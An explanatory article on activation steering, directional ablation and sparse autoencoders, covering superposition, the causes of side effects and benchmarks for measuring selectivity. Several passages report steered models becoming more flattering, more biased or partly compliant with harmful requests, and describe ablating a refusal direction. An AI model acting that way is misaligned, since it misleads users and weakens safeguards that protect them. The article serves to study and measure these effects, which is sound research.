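# Steering and ablation with fewer side effects: the methods, and what they show about superposition

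## Why does changing one direction in a model change other behaviour?

Activation steering and ablation change a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and ablation removes a component from them. Both edits take little compute and have changed behaviours as different as flattery, refusal and the sentiment of film reviews, but they usually disturb other behaviour too.

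In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, using only settings with an estimated drop in score of no more than three percentage points on three standard tests of knowledge and common sense. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, still fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%. The arithmetic figure is noisy because Raj used 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 steered conditions showed a clear fall individually.

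A side effect is any change in behaviour other than the intended one. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so pushing activations along one also changes the others. The arithmetic is sound, but at least three other mechanisms also cause side effects.

### Activations, features and superposition

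A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, at each layer, it computes a long list of numbers called an activation. Most current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Raj steered, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. An edit to the stream at layer 13 is therefore part of the input to every later layer.

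A feature is a property of the input or output that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this review is favourable". Work on steering mostly assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the assumption as a weighted sum. If features 1, 2 and so on have the values x₁, x₂, …, then the activation is

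x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. To read a feature back, one takes the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. That number is the feature's readout. For two directions of length 1, the dot product also measures their overlap. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles.

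Sentiment is one of the better-studied cases. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to look for a positive-to-negative direction in small models. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions overlapped with one another by 0.73 to 0.99, and with a random direction by at most 0.024. One method needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, yet it gave sensible scores to words in the French translation of *Harry Potter*.

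A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions. It has room for vastly more that are nearly orthogonal, a number that grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues asked whether networks make use of this. They trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then recover them:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and b is a constant that training sets for each feature. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented more features than it had dimensions when the features were rare enough, which is called superposition. When the features were nearly always present, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented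 all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference, meaning a change in one feature's readout that comes from another feature whose direction overlaps with it. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, so a feature with value 1 also registers as 0.31 at each neighbour and as −0.81 at the two far corners. The ReLU alone turns the negative numbers into zero, and a negative b can do the same to the 0.31. When features are rare, they seldom occur together, so their interference seldom adds up to more than the threshold can remove. Without the ReLU, the toy networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

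Elhage and colleagues warned in 2022 that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, defines superposition more strictly. Features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover the value of each to a stated accuracy. A neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition. If two orthogonal feature directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions do not overlap.

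### Steering, ablation and sparse autoencoders

To steer towards a behaviour, one needs a vector for it. The usual recipe is the difference in means. Researchers collect pairs of texts, one with the behaviour and one without, record the activation h for each, and average the differences:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Raj used pairs made of one question with two opposed answers, 900 of them for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. While the model generates text, the edit replaces each activation x at a chosen layer with

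x′ = x + αv

where the number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. A given α means different things in different models, since activations vary in size, so Raj also reported the length of αv divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer.

Directional ablation needs a direction â of length 1, often the same difference in means after rescaling, as in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026). The edit subtracts whatever component the activation has along it:

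x′ = x − (x·â)â

After this subtraction, the readout along â is exactly zero. Unlike steering, which adds the same amount to every activation, ablation removes an amount that depends on the activation. Later layers can write the component back, so researchers generally repeat the subtraction at every layer and token. Researchers tend to credit the technique to Arditi and colleagues, who used it on refusal in 2024, though Tigges and colleagues had already used an edit of the same name on sentiment. Their ablation removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone, where the model had stored the sentiment of the preceding clause. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reported that ablating a positive-to-negative axis lowered sentiment accuracy in three Llama and Qwen models, while ablating random directions did not.

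Almost any edit to a model changes its text somewhat, so random directions make a useful baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a random direction at all 80 layers of a model changed 42 of 50 completions in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but the behaviour under study persisted. Removing the direction fitted to that behaviour suppressed most of it, leaving 9 and 5 cases. A change in wording is therefore weak evidence that a particular direction matters.

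Difference in means requires someone to name the behaviour first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) proposes features without being told what to look for. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

x ≈ Dz + constant

Each column of D is a decoder vector, the direction that the SAE assigns to one feature. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a dictionary of 65,536 such vectors for the small model Gemma 2 2B and keeps only the 20 largest values for each activation. Researchers name an SAE feature by looking at the text on which it is active, and can then steer with its decoder vector.

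The dictionary is an estimate and can be wrong. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE feature for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short", where a feature specific to that word activated in its place. An edit to the S feature at that token would be based on a false account of what the model represents there.

### A worked example

Suppose two features, a and b, have directions of length 1 with a dot product of 0.1. A later layer reads b along b's direction, and any readout below 1 has no effect.

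If we add 8 units of a to an activation that contains neither feature, the readout of b rises by 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. That is below the threshold, so nothing downstream changes. If we add 16 units instead, with the same overlap of 0.1, the readout of b rises by 1.6. That is above the threshold, so the later layer responds as if b were weakly present.

The threshold gives less protection than this suggests. If another active feature already contributes 0.3 to b's readout, 8 units of a are enough to raise it past the threshold, to 1.1. And if b is present with a value of 3, its readout is already past the threshold, so the threshold removes none of the 0.8 that a adds.

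Suppose instead that we ablate a from an activation that consists of 5 units of b and no a. Because a and b overlap, the activation's readout along a is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ablation therefore removes 0.5a, which lowers b's readout by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, from 5 to 4.95. The loss is only 1% because the overlap is applied twice, first in the readout along a and then in the effect on b of removing it. Steering with α units of a shifts b's readout by α(a·b), which has no upper limit, while ablating a from an activation made of b alone reduces b's readout by the fraction (a·b)². If many other features contribute to the readout along a, ablation removes all of their contributions together, and the effect on b can be larger.

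The example assumes that the network reads b along b's own direction, which may not be true. With only two features, a later layer could read along a direction orthogonal to a and still pick up 99.5% of b, so changing a would not affect the reading. When there are more features than dimensions, a linear readout cannot avoid interference for all of them at once, and the total overlap between unit feature directions cannot fall below a certain minimum. Experiments are needed to find out which features a trained network protects from interference in this way.

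### Four causes of a side effect

Overlap between feature directions causes the side effect in the example, and it is the only one of the four mechanisms that is interference from superposition. Miller and colleagues derived how this interference scales in an idealised linear model. Pushing a feature by δ adds a term to their bound on the output error, proportional to δ² times the sum of the feature's squared dot products with all other features. For a and b above, with δ = 8, that product is 64 × 0.01 = 0.64, the square of the 0.8 in the example.

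They also tested whether less overlap makes edits cleaner. They trained SAEs with a penalty on overlap between decoder vectors, adapted Gemma 2 2B around each SAE, and then swapped the feature for one male first name with the feature for another in 3,960 arithmetic problems. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% with no penalty, and arithmetic accuracy was about the same. The name result measures the intended effect, and the evidence for fewer side effects is weak. The strongest penalty preserved slightly more of the original wording than no penalty did (0.773 against 0.763), but the two weaker penalties preserved less.

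A steering vector can also include directions for behaviours other than the intended one. Suppose the friendly answers in the training pairs are longer than the unfriendly ones. The difference in means is then roughly a + 0.5c, where a is friendliness and c is length, so adding 8 times this vector also adds 4 units of length. This happens even if a and c are orthogonal, so it does not require superposition, although *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) raises this kind of contamination in connection with superposition.

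A simulation by Bhattarai and Alhanai helps to distinguish the effect of a poorly estimated vector from that of overlap between features. They built artificial activations from overlapping directions, so that they knew the true one, and computed the usual difference in means. They also calculated the squared distance between the two group averages divided by the scatter within the groups. This statistic correlated at 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction, and at −0.01 with the maximum overlap among the features. In six real models, it correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their results are correlations, and they measured the success of steering, not its side effects. Still, poor estimation looks like a separate problem from overlap.

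Sometimes two behaviours change together because the model has learned to associate them. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such links on purpose. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three invented characters with two traits each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from keeping their friends. Training on the documents did not by itself make the model show either trait. But when the researchers steered the model towards a character's first trait, the second appeared as well, in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of answers for the three characters. The same steering did not produce the second trait in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

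Two further tests make overlap an unlikely explanation. Hahm and colleagues subtracted the second trait's direction from the steering vector, and the second trait still reached 70%, 80% and 60% when they steered again. They also instructed the model to show the first trait, without any steering. The second trait then appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, compared with none in the model without the documents. The steering figures are the best results from a sweep of layers and strengths, so small differences among them mean little. A link like this may lie in the later layers. The text the model has already written may also link the traits, since a model that has written two sentences as Ducky receives them as input and continues in character.

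The last cause is that a push may carry the activation too far, into a region that the later layers were never trained on, where their output need not make sense. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) attributes incoherent output to activations that stray far from their natural distribution, and adds that using several vectors at several layers can compound the problem. The clearest numbers come from a study of image generators, described by Shi and colleagues, in which Cassano and colleagues used SAE features to erase concepts from pictures. At a medium strength, between 44.7% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the SAE, and 43.1% to 61% of the images had visible flaws, compared with 1% or 2% without the edit. Cassano and colleagues then used the SAE features only to find the image patches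 that contained the concept, and replaced those patches instead of pushing on them. For one method, the rate of flawed images fell from 57% to 16.3%, which shows that the features had located the concept correctly and that the push had caused much of the damage.

Ablation can cause the same problem, even though it only removes a component of the activations. If the value along some direction is always near 20 on ordinary text, and the concept moves it between 18 and 22, then setting it to zero puts the activations far outside their normal range. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this point about directional ablation and gives the example of an RWKV model whose output became nonsense. One remedy is an affine edit, which allows a nonzero value to represent the concept's absence. Least-squares concept erasure is the version that changes the activations least.

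### What each cause predicts

The four causes respond differently to the same manipulations. The table shows the results to expect if steering towards behaviour a has a side effect on behaviour b, and only one of the causes is responsible for it.

| Manipulation | Overlap | Contaminated vector | Real link | Outside the usual range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the vector for a from different examples | Effect stays | Effect changes or goes | Effect stays | Effect stays if the length is the same |
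| Ask for a in the prompt, with no edit | Little or no effect | No effect | Effect appears | No effect |
| Subtract b's direction from the vector | Effect goes | Effect goes if b was the contaminant | Effect stays | Effect stays |
| Push equally far in a random direction | Faint effects on many behaviours | No comparable effect on b | No comparable effect on b | Similar general damage |
| Steer towards b and measure a | Equal shift in the readout per unit | No reason for an equal effect | Possibly no effect | Similar general damage |

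Prompting is probably the most informative of these for detecting a real link, because it involves no vector. However, when a prompt makes feature a active, a still overlaps with b. The table lists "little or no effect" because training has had the chance to set thresholds that filter out interference at the strengths a normally reaches. To find out whether a link runs through the model's own text, one can hold the text fixed and compare activations with and without the edit. This removes any part of the effect that depends on what the model has just written.

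Across Raj's steered models, the loss in predicting ordinary text rose closely with the relative size of the push (a rank correlation of 0.819). This does little to identify the cause, because both overlap and distance from the usual range would produce that pattern. Raj also tested random directions of equal length, which had almost no effect on the target behaviour, so the learned direction matters for the intended change. Finding the cause of the damage would require the text-prediction loss under those same random directions, which Raj's controls did not include. Even that comparison would not remove overlap completely. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a dot product of about 0.016 with any given feature, so a push of 16 units shifts each readout by about 0.25. That shift is well under the threshold in the worked example, but it is spread over every feature the model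 has.

The symmetry in the table's last row also holds only at the layer of the edit. The dot product of a with b is the same as that of b with a, but later layers may amplify a small change in one and barely respond to a small change in the other. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a method that steers towards each behaviour in turn at several strengths, scores all the others, and records the slope of each score against the strength. This gives every pair of behaviours two slopes, one for steering towards each, and a large gap between them cannot come from the dot product alone.

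Researchers can most easily compute the overlap between two steering vectors, but superposition concerns the overlap between the underlying features. If the examples for two behaviours share an irrelevant property, such as length, both vectors will contain it and will overlap even where the features do not. Raj found a rank correlation of 0.29 between the overlap of two steering vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour. Either interference from superposition or irrelevant properties shared by the vectors could produce such a correlation.

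## How can one tell that an edit is more selective than another?

An edit is more selective than another if it causes fewer side effects for the same change in the intended behaviour. The change must be the same because side effects generally shrink as an edit gets weaker, so a method that halves them may only be steering less strongly.

### Comparing edits at the same target effect

Suppose two edits, A and B, both make a model more polite. The table gives invented results at four strengths. The target effect is the rise in polite answers, and the side effect is the fall in arithmetic accuracy, both in percentage points.

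| Strength | A: politeness gained | A: accuracy lost | B: politeness gained | B: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 40 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 16 |

B is the more selective edit because it lowers accuracy less than A does for the same gain in politeness. For a gain of 20 points, A lowers accuracy by 3 points and B by 2. For a gain of 40 points, A lowers accuracy by 10 points and B by 5. Comparing the two at equal strength would wrongly favor A. At strength 2, A lowers accuracy by 3 points and B by 5, but A raises politeness by only 20 points and B by 40. A needs strength 4 to match that gain.

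Dividing the target effect by the side effect can still rank the wrong edit as more selective, because the ratio depends on the strength. A at strength 1 has a ratio of 10 and B at strength 2 has a ratio of 8, even though B has the smaller side effect at both matched levels. If the target effect grows in proportion to the strength α and the side effect in proportion to α², the ratio is proportional to 1/α, so halving the strength doubles it. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), which proposes a quadratic measure of damage, notes that the quality of steering depends heavily on the coefficient.

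A fair comparison therefore needs several strengths for each method, and preferably several target levels, since one edit can be more selective for small changes and the other for large ones. Averages can also hide differences between inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a finding by Tan and colleagues that difference-in-means vectors move behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. An edit that adds 60 points on half the inputs and subtracts 20 on the other half has the same average effect as one that adds 20 everywhere, but few people would call the two equally selective.

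### Scores that combine both effects

Most benchmarks put the intended effect and the damage into a single number. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. They used 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model acting as judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

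score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three is zero, the score is zero. An unedited model that answers perfectly but never mentions the concept gets 0, and so does a steered model that writes only about the bridge and ignores the instruction. For each concept and method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and measured its score on five others.

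Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 out of 2 on average. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. It trains one vector both to detect the concept and to produce it. Difference in means scored 0.239, and adding an SAE's decoder vector scored 0.165.

Answers with the same overall score can differ in the target effect. An answer with a faint trace of the concept but perfect marks otherwise (1, 2, 2) scores 1.5, and so does an answer full of the concept that only partly follows the instruction (2, 1, 2). Wu and colleagues also plotted the concept score against the instruction score as the strength varied, so methods can be compared with one of these scores held equal. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at every level of instruction-following. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell as the strength increased, so two strengths can give the same target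 effect. The comparison should use the weaker one, because instruction-following only got worse with strength.

How researchers choose SAE features also affects the ranking. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled forum posts to match features to concepts. Their results came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but not to the result for prompting. They credit the improvement to how they selected and labelled the features. They discarded features with a low estimated ability to steer, then kept only the 50 best-matched pairs of feature and label.

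AxBench measures damage only within the steered answer. A vector that also made the model more flattering would lose no points as long as the answer stayed fluent and on topic. A test can catch such effects only if it measures something else that the edit should not change.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, did this with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. Suppose a method has found the part of the activation that encodes a city's continent. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researchers replace that part with the value it takes in a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". They then make the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The test has three scores:

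- Cause is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute changes as intended.
- Isolation is the share in which the other attributes stay the same.
- The overall score is the average of the two.

An edit that does nothing has a Cause near 0% and an isolation near 100%, so its overall score is about 50%. A perfect swap of the whole city would also score about 50%, with Cause near 100% and isolation near 0%, so a score near 50% is not evidence of selectivity. On Llama 2 7B, with entities the method had not seen, an SAE scored 48.6% and replacing the full activation scored 40.5%. The best method scored 60.1%, and 65.6% on unfamiliar wordings of the prompts. Enlarging the replaced part from about 1% to 50% of the available dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered isolation, the same trade-off as in the table of invented strengths.

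The best method trains a subspace so that editing it changes the chosen attribute and leaves the others alone. Without the second objective, editing the subspace for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Adding that objective greatly reduced such effects, so part of the damage was avoidable and came from how the researchers had found the subspace. Country and language were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods, as were latitude and longitude. RAVEL does not show whether this is because their directions overlap or because the model has learned to infer one from the other.

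Newer SAEs score higher in SAEBench, a suite of SAE tests that includes a version of RAVEL. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.717 on Gemma 2 2B, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation. The earlier 48.6% came from a different model, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each SAEBench test five times on the same SAE. A difference of 0.004 between two single runs is reliable for RAVEL's overall score, but for Cause alone the difference has to reach 0.075. The overall score is an average of Cause and isolation, so it can be this much steadier than Cause only if isolation tends to rise when Cause falls from one run to the next. Anyone comparing isolation at equal Cause therefore needs several runs. Retraining the SAE adds more noise. In *Inference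 and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.009 across five training runs.

Two other selectivity scores in the suite did worse in Chanin's audit. One, targeted probe perturbation, removes the SAE features most important to a classifier for one category and measures how much more this degrades that classifier than the classifiers for other categories. When the test removed 500 features, its scores fell as the SAE trained, so it would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one.

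### Measuring other safety behaviours

RAVEL covers closely related facts, but the more worrying side effects of steering are on distant behaviours. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer three small chat models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then measured the change on 18 datasets in nine areas, including flattery, moral judgement and reasoning.

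Their measure of the target effect, called effectiveness, is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves. Raising a score from 80% to 90% gives 0.5, because it closes half of the gap to 100%. Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target area:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

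If three other scores change by 0, 0 and −9 points, the entanglement is √27, or about 5.2 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight and counts an improvement as much as a loss of the same size. When Siu and colleagues separated the two, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total.

Steering the models to refuse less changed their reasoning by only 0.9 points but their social behaviours by 12.9 points, almost all of it for the worse. These behaviours include flattery and attempts to keep the user talking.

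Siu and colleagues also report effectiveness divided by entanglement, a ratio that has the weakness described above. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the ratio was 9.68 for an affine edit against refusal and 8.37 for a method called LAT when steering against bias. These ratios are similar even though the affine edit closed more than half of the gap to its target and no bias edit closed as much as 20%.

Their comparison of three settings is more informative. The standard setting rejects any edit that shifts the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. The second setting removes this filter, which made steering on refusal and hallucination more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. The conditional setting also has no filter, but it applies the edit only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a stored vector.

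For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as the unfiltered setting, and its entanglement was close to that of the standard setting. Because effectiveness was about equal, this is good evidence of a gain in selectivity. For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement. It did poorly on bias because the prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the edit switched on too often. Some side effects also remained. Conditional steering against one kind of hallucination made Llama 3.1 8B more biased and partly compliant with harmful requests.

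A condition of this kind lowers entanglement because the edit is not applied to unrelated prompts. The result does not show whether the edit has fewer side effects on the prompts where it is applied. Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as the simplest explanation of the side effects, but present this as an untested hypothesis.

### Random edits and capability tests

Steering with a random direction of equal length shows how much damage any push of that size would do. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which covers 67 behaviours, found that random directions changed the judged scores by about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the median significant side effect of a learned direction was 0.20 to 0.25. At those strengths, the size of the push explains little of the side effects, which depend on its direction. The study used only strengths at which the text did not degenerate,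 so a random push might do more harm at higher strengths. A random direction usually has almost no target effect, so it usually can't be compared with a learned direction at equal target effect.

For an edit that removes several directions at once, the corresponding control removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions (the same rank). The two edits can still differ in size. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average k/d of an activation's squared length, so removing 40 random dimensions out of 4,096 removes only about 1% of it. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a subspace fitted to them may remove far more. A stricter control also matches the amount removed.

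SAEs need random controls too. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features.

Capability benchmarks, such as science or arithmetic questions, are easy to run and need no judge, but they miss many side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, average entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2 points for every steered area, so a researcher who checked only reasoning would have approved edits that made the models much more flattering. The choice of benchmark also matters. Raj's steered models lost 10 points on arithmetic at settings chosen to preserve scores on three other capability tests.

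### Judges and short answers

Language models grade many of these tests, and their reliability varies with the behaviour. Siu and colleagues compared their judges with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect. Kappa was 0.92 for refusal and 0.86 for factual answers. For the social behaviours, they cite an average of 0.71 reported by the test's creators. The largest side effects in the study were on these social behaviours, and they are among the least certain because agreement is lower and each behaviour has only about 110 prompts. Siu and colleagues advise reading these results as trends.

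*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* includes two useful checks. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), and answer length accounted for at most 19% of the measured side effects. Two judges can still share a bias, which only human ratings would reveal. AxBench has a further weakness because the same judge helps choose the steering strength and then gives the final score, so the chosen strength may suit that judge's biases.

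Short outputs hide other problems. AxBench stops each answer at 128 tokens. SteeringSafety stops at 64, roughly 50 English words, and allows a single token for multiple-choice questions. These tests would not detect a model that starts to repeat itself after a page, or one that drifts because it keeps reading its own steered text. Siu and colleagues list the 64-token limit and the lack of reasoning before the answer among their study's weaknesses.

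Even a one-token answer can be hard to score. On questions about political views, the steered versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave none of the permitted answers 66.7% of the time in the standard setting. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted answers. This comparison measures a shift in political preference even when the model no longer answers the question, but the entanglement score omits the failure to answer.

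## Can a sparse autoencoder help to find a cleaner steering vector?

Testing a steered model on several behaviours takes a separate dataset for each. An SAE is an easier way to check for changes, because it gives the values of thousands of features for any text the model writes. Researchers have used SAEs this way to design steering vectors, and to filter unrelated features out of vectors they already had. The resulting vectors usually produce more of the target behaviour than a plain difference-in-means vector does, while keeping the text readable. It is much less clear whether they cause fewer side effects, because few of the studies measured any side effects other than a loss of fluency.

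### Features that detect and features that act

The text that activates an SAE feature can be a poor guide to choosing a decoder vector for steering, because steering with that vector can produce something different. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, describe a feature of Gemma 2 2B that is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its decoder vector made the model write the digits of years. Another feature was active on the word "say", and steering with it increased the activation of a feature for "hello".

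Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next. They start by multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature most directly promotes. They then compute two scores:

- The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20.
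- The output score is the rise in probability of the best-placed of the 20, weighted by its rank, when they amplify the feature once after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

A feature for the word "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no clear effect at medium strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Input features were common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third, and few features scored highly on both.

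Choosing an input feature by mistake probably makes side effects worse. Such a feature hardly affects the output, so you have to steer it more strongly, which also changes every overlapping feature more.

On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average SAE score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the lower scores Wu and colleagues had published for SAEs (0.191 and 0.140). Arad and colleagues' comparison with other methods also gives SAEs an advantage, because discarding a feature removes its concept from the SAE average, while the published scores for the other methods cover all the concepts.

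When Jørgensen and Hansen selected features without the output score, steering was only modestly worse, perhaps because their better labels served much the same purpose.

Choosing the features that respond most easily to steering also carries a risk, because they may be the ones that overlap most with others. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured the smallest push along each feature that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose decoder vectors had close neighbours needed a smaller push, with rank correlations as strong as −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their explanation is that the push also moves the neighbours, some of which promote refusal too. They did not measure side effects.

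### Designing a vector from its measured effects

Chalnev and colleagues' solution is to measure what many vectors do to the model's text, and then work backwards to a vector with the desired effect. They call this SAE-targeted steering, or SAE-TS. It has four steps:

1. Collect 50,000 vectors to try. Chalnev and colleagues used the decoder vectors of a large SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.
2. Scale each vector so that adding it raises the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by 0.5. Some directions need a much larger push than others to do this.
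3. Let the steered model write short texts, feed them back into the model, and record the average value of each feature in a smaller SAE with 16,384 features. Subtract the averages for unsteered text. The result is a list y of 16,384 effects.
4. Fit a linear map that predicts the effects from the vector.

The map is

y ≈ xM + b

where x is the vector rescaled to length 1. M has one column for each SAE feature, and b is the part of the effect that does not depend on x. To steer towards feature j, one takes its column Mⱼ and subtracts a correction:

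s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. Mⱼ is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature j. Mb is the direction whose predicted effects most resemble b, so subtracting it offsets the changes that steering causes regardless of which vector is used. The last step is to rescale s to length 1 and choose a steering strength.

Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on nine topics, including weddings, London and conspiracy theories. For each vector and strength, the model wrote 256 continuations of "I think", each 32 tokens long. A language model rated the texts for topic and coherence, and the score was the average topic rating times the average coherence rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At the best strength for each topic, the average score was 0.360 for SAE-TS, 0.217 for difference in means and 0.129 for the plain decoder vector.

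Part of this lead comes from the London topic, where SAE-TS scored 0.538 and difference in means scored 0.048. Without London, the average lead over difference in means falls from 0.14 to 0.10. The average lead was also smaller on Gemma 2 9B, where SAE-TS scored 0.338 and difference in means scored 0.253. On that model, difference in means scored higher on four of the nine topics and about the same on a fifth. The larger model's SAE had no feature for London alone, so Chalnev and colleagues combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

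The score is a weak test of selectivity. It multiplies two averages, so a vector could score 0.25 if half its texts were on topic but incoherent and the other half were coherent but off topic, even though no text was both. Like the AxBench score, it also covers only the steered text. One side effect appeared in the samples at strengths above 160, well past the best strength, where the London vector produced text almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

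### Why asking for no other changes works worse

Apart from the correction for b, the formula for s ignores the effects on all other features. The map M allows a more direct approach, which is to solve for the vector that raises feature j and leaves everything else unchanged. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have only 2,304 numbers, too few to control 16,384 effects exactly. The pseudoinverse of M gives the solution with the smallest squared error. Leaving out b, and writing Mⱼ as a row, it is

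x = Mⱼ(MMᵀ)⁻¹

This vector did worse than SAE-TS on all nine topics, even though it looks ideally selective. Its average score was 0.120, slightly below the plain decoder vector's. On Christianity, the score fell from 0.330 to 0.003.

Chalnev and colleagues explain this by the scaling in step 2. Suppose vector p raises feature j by 0.5 per unit and reaches the loss limit at 20 units, while vector q raises it by 0.3 per unit and reaches the limit at 60. Their recorded effects are then 10 and 18. The fit treats both vectors as having length 1, so column Mⱼ points more towards q than p, and q does less damage for the same effect on j. The column therefore reflects side effects, at least those that make the model worse at predicting text.

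That explains why SAE-TS can do well without an explicit constraint, but not fully why adding one does so much harm, since a redundant constraint should change little.

Noise in M could be part of the answer. The pseudoinverse starts from the same column Mⱼ but divides its component along each direction by the square of how strongly M responds to that direction. Suppose the responses along two directions are 10 and 1, and Mⱼ is (2, 0.2). The pseudoinverse gives (0.02, 0.2), so the second component goes from a tenth of the first to ten times the first. If the 0.2 was a measurement error and the true value is 0, Mⱼ is off by about 6 degrees, but the pseudoinverse solution is off by about 84. Chalnev and colleagues estimated M from samples of generated text, and sampling error matters most along directions with weak effects.

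It may also be impossible to reach the target of raising one feature while all the others stay fixed. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with the decoder vector for weddings, features for wedding invitations, marriage, family visits and famous couples all rose. Text about a wedding normally contains such things, so text that raises the wedding feature alone hardly exists. The least-squares solution may therefore lose most of the increase in the wedding feature to keep the others constant.

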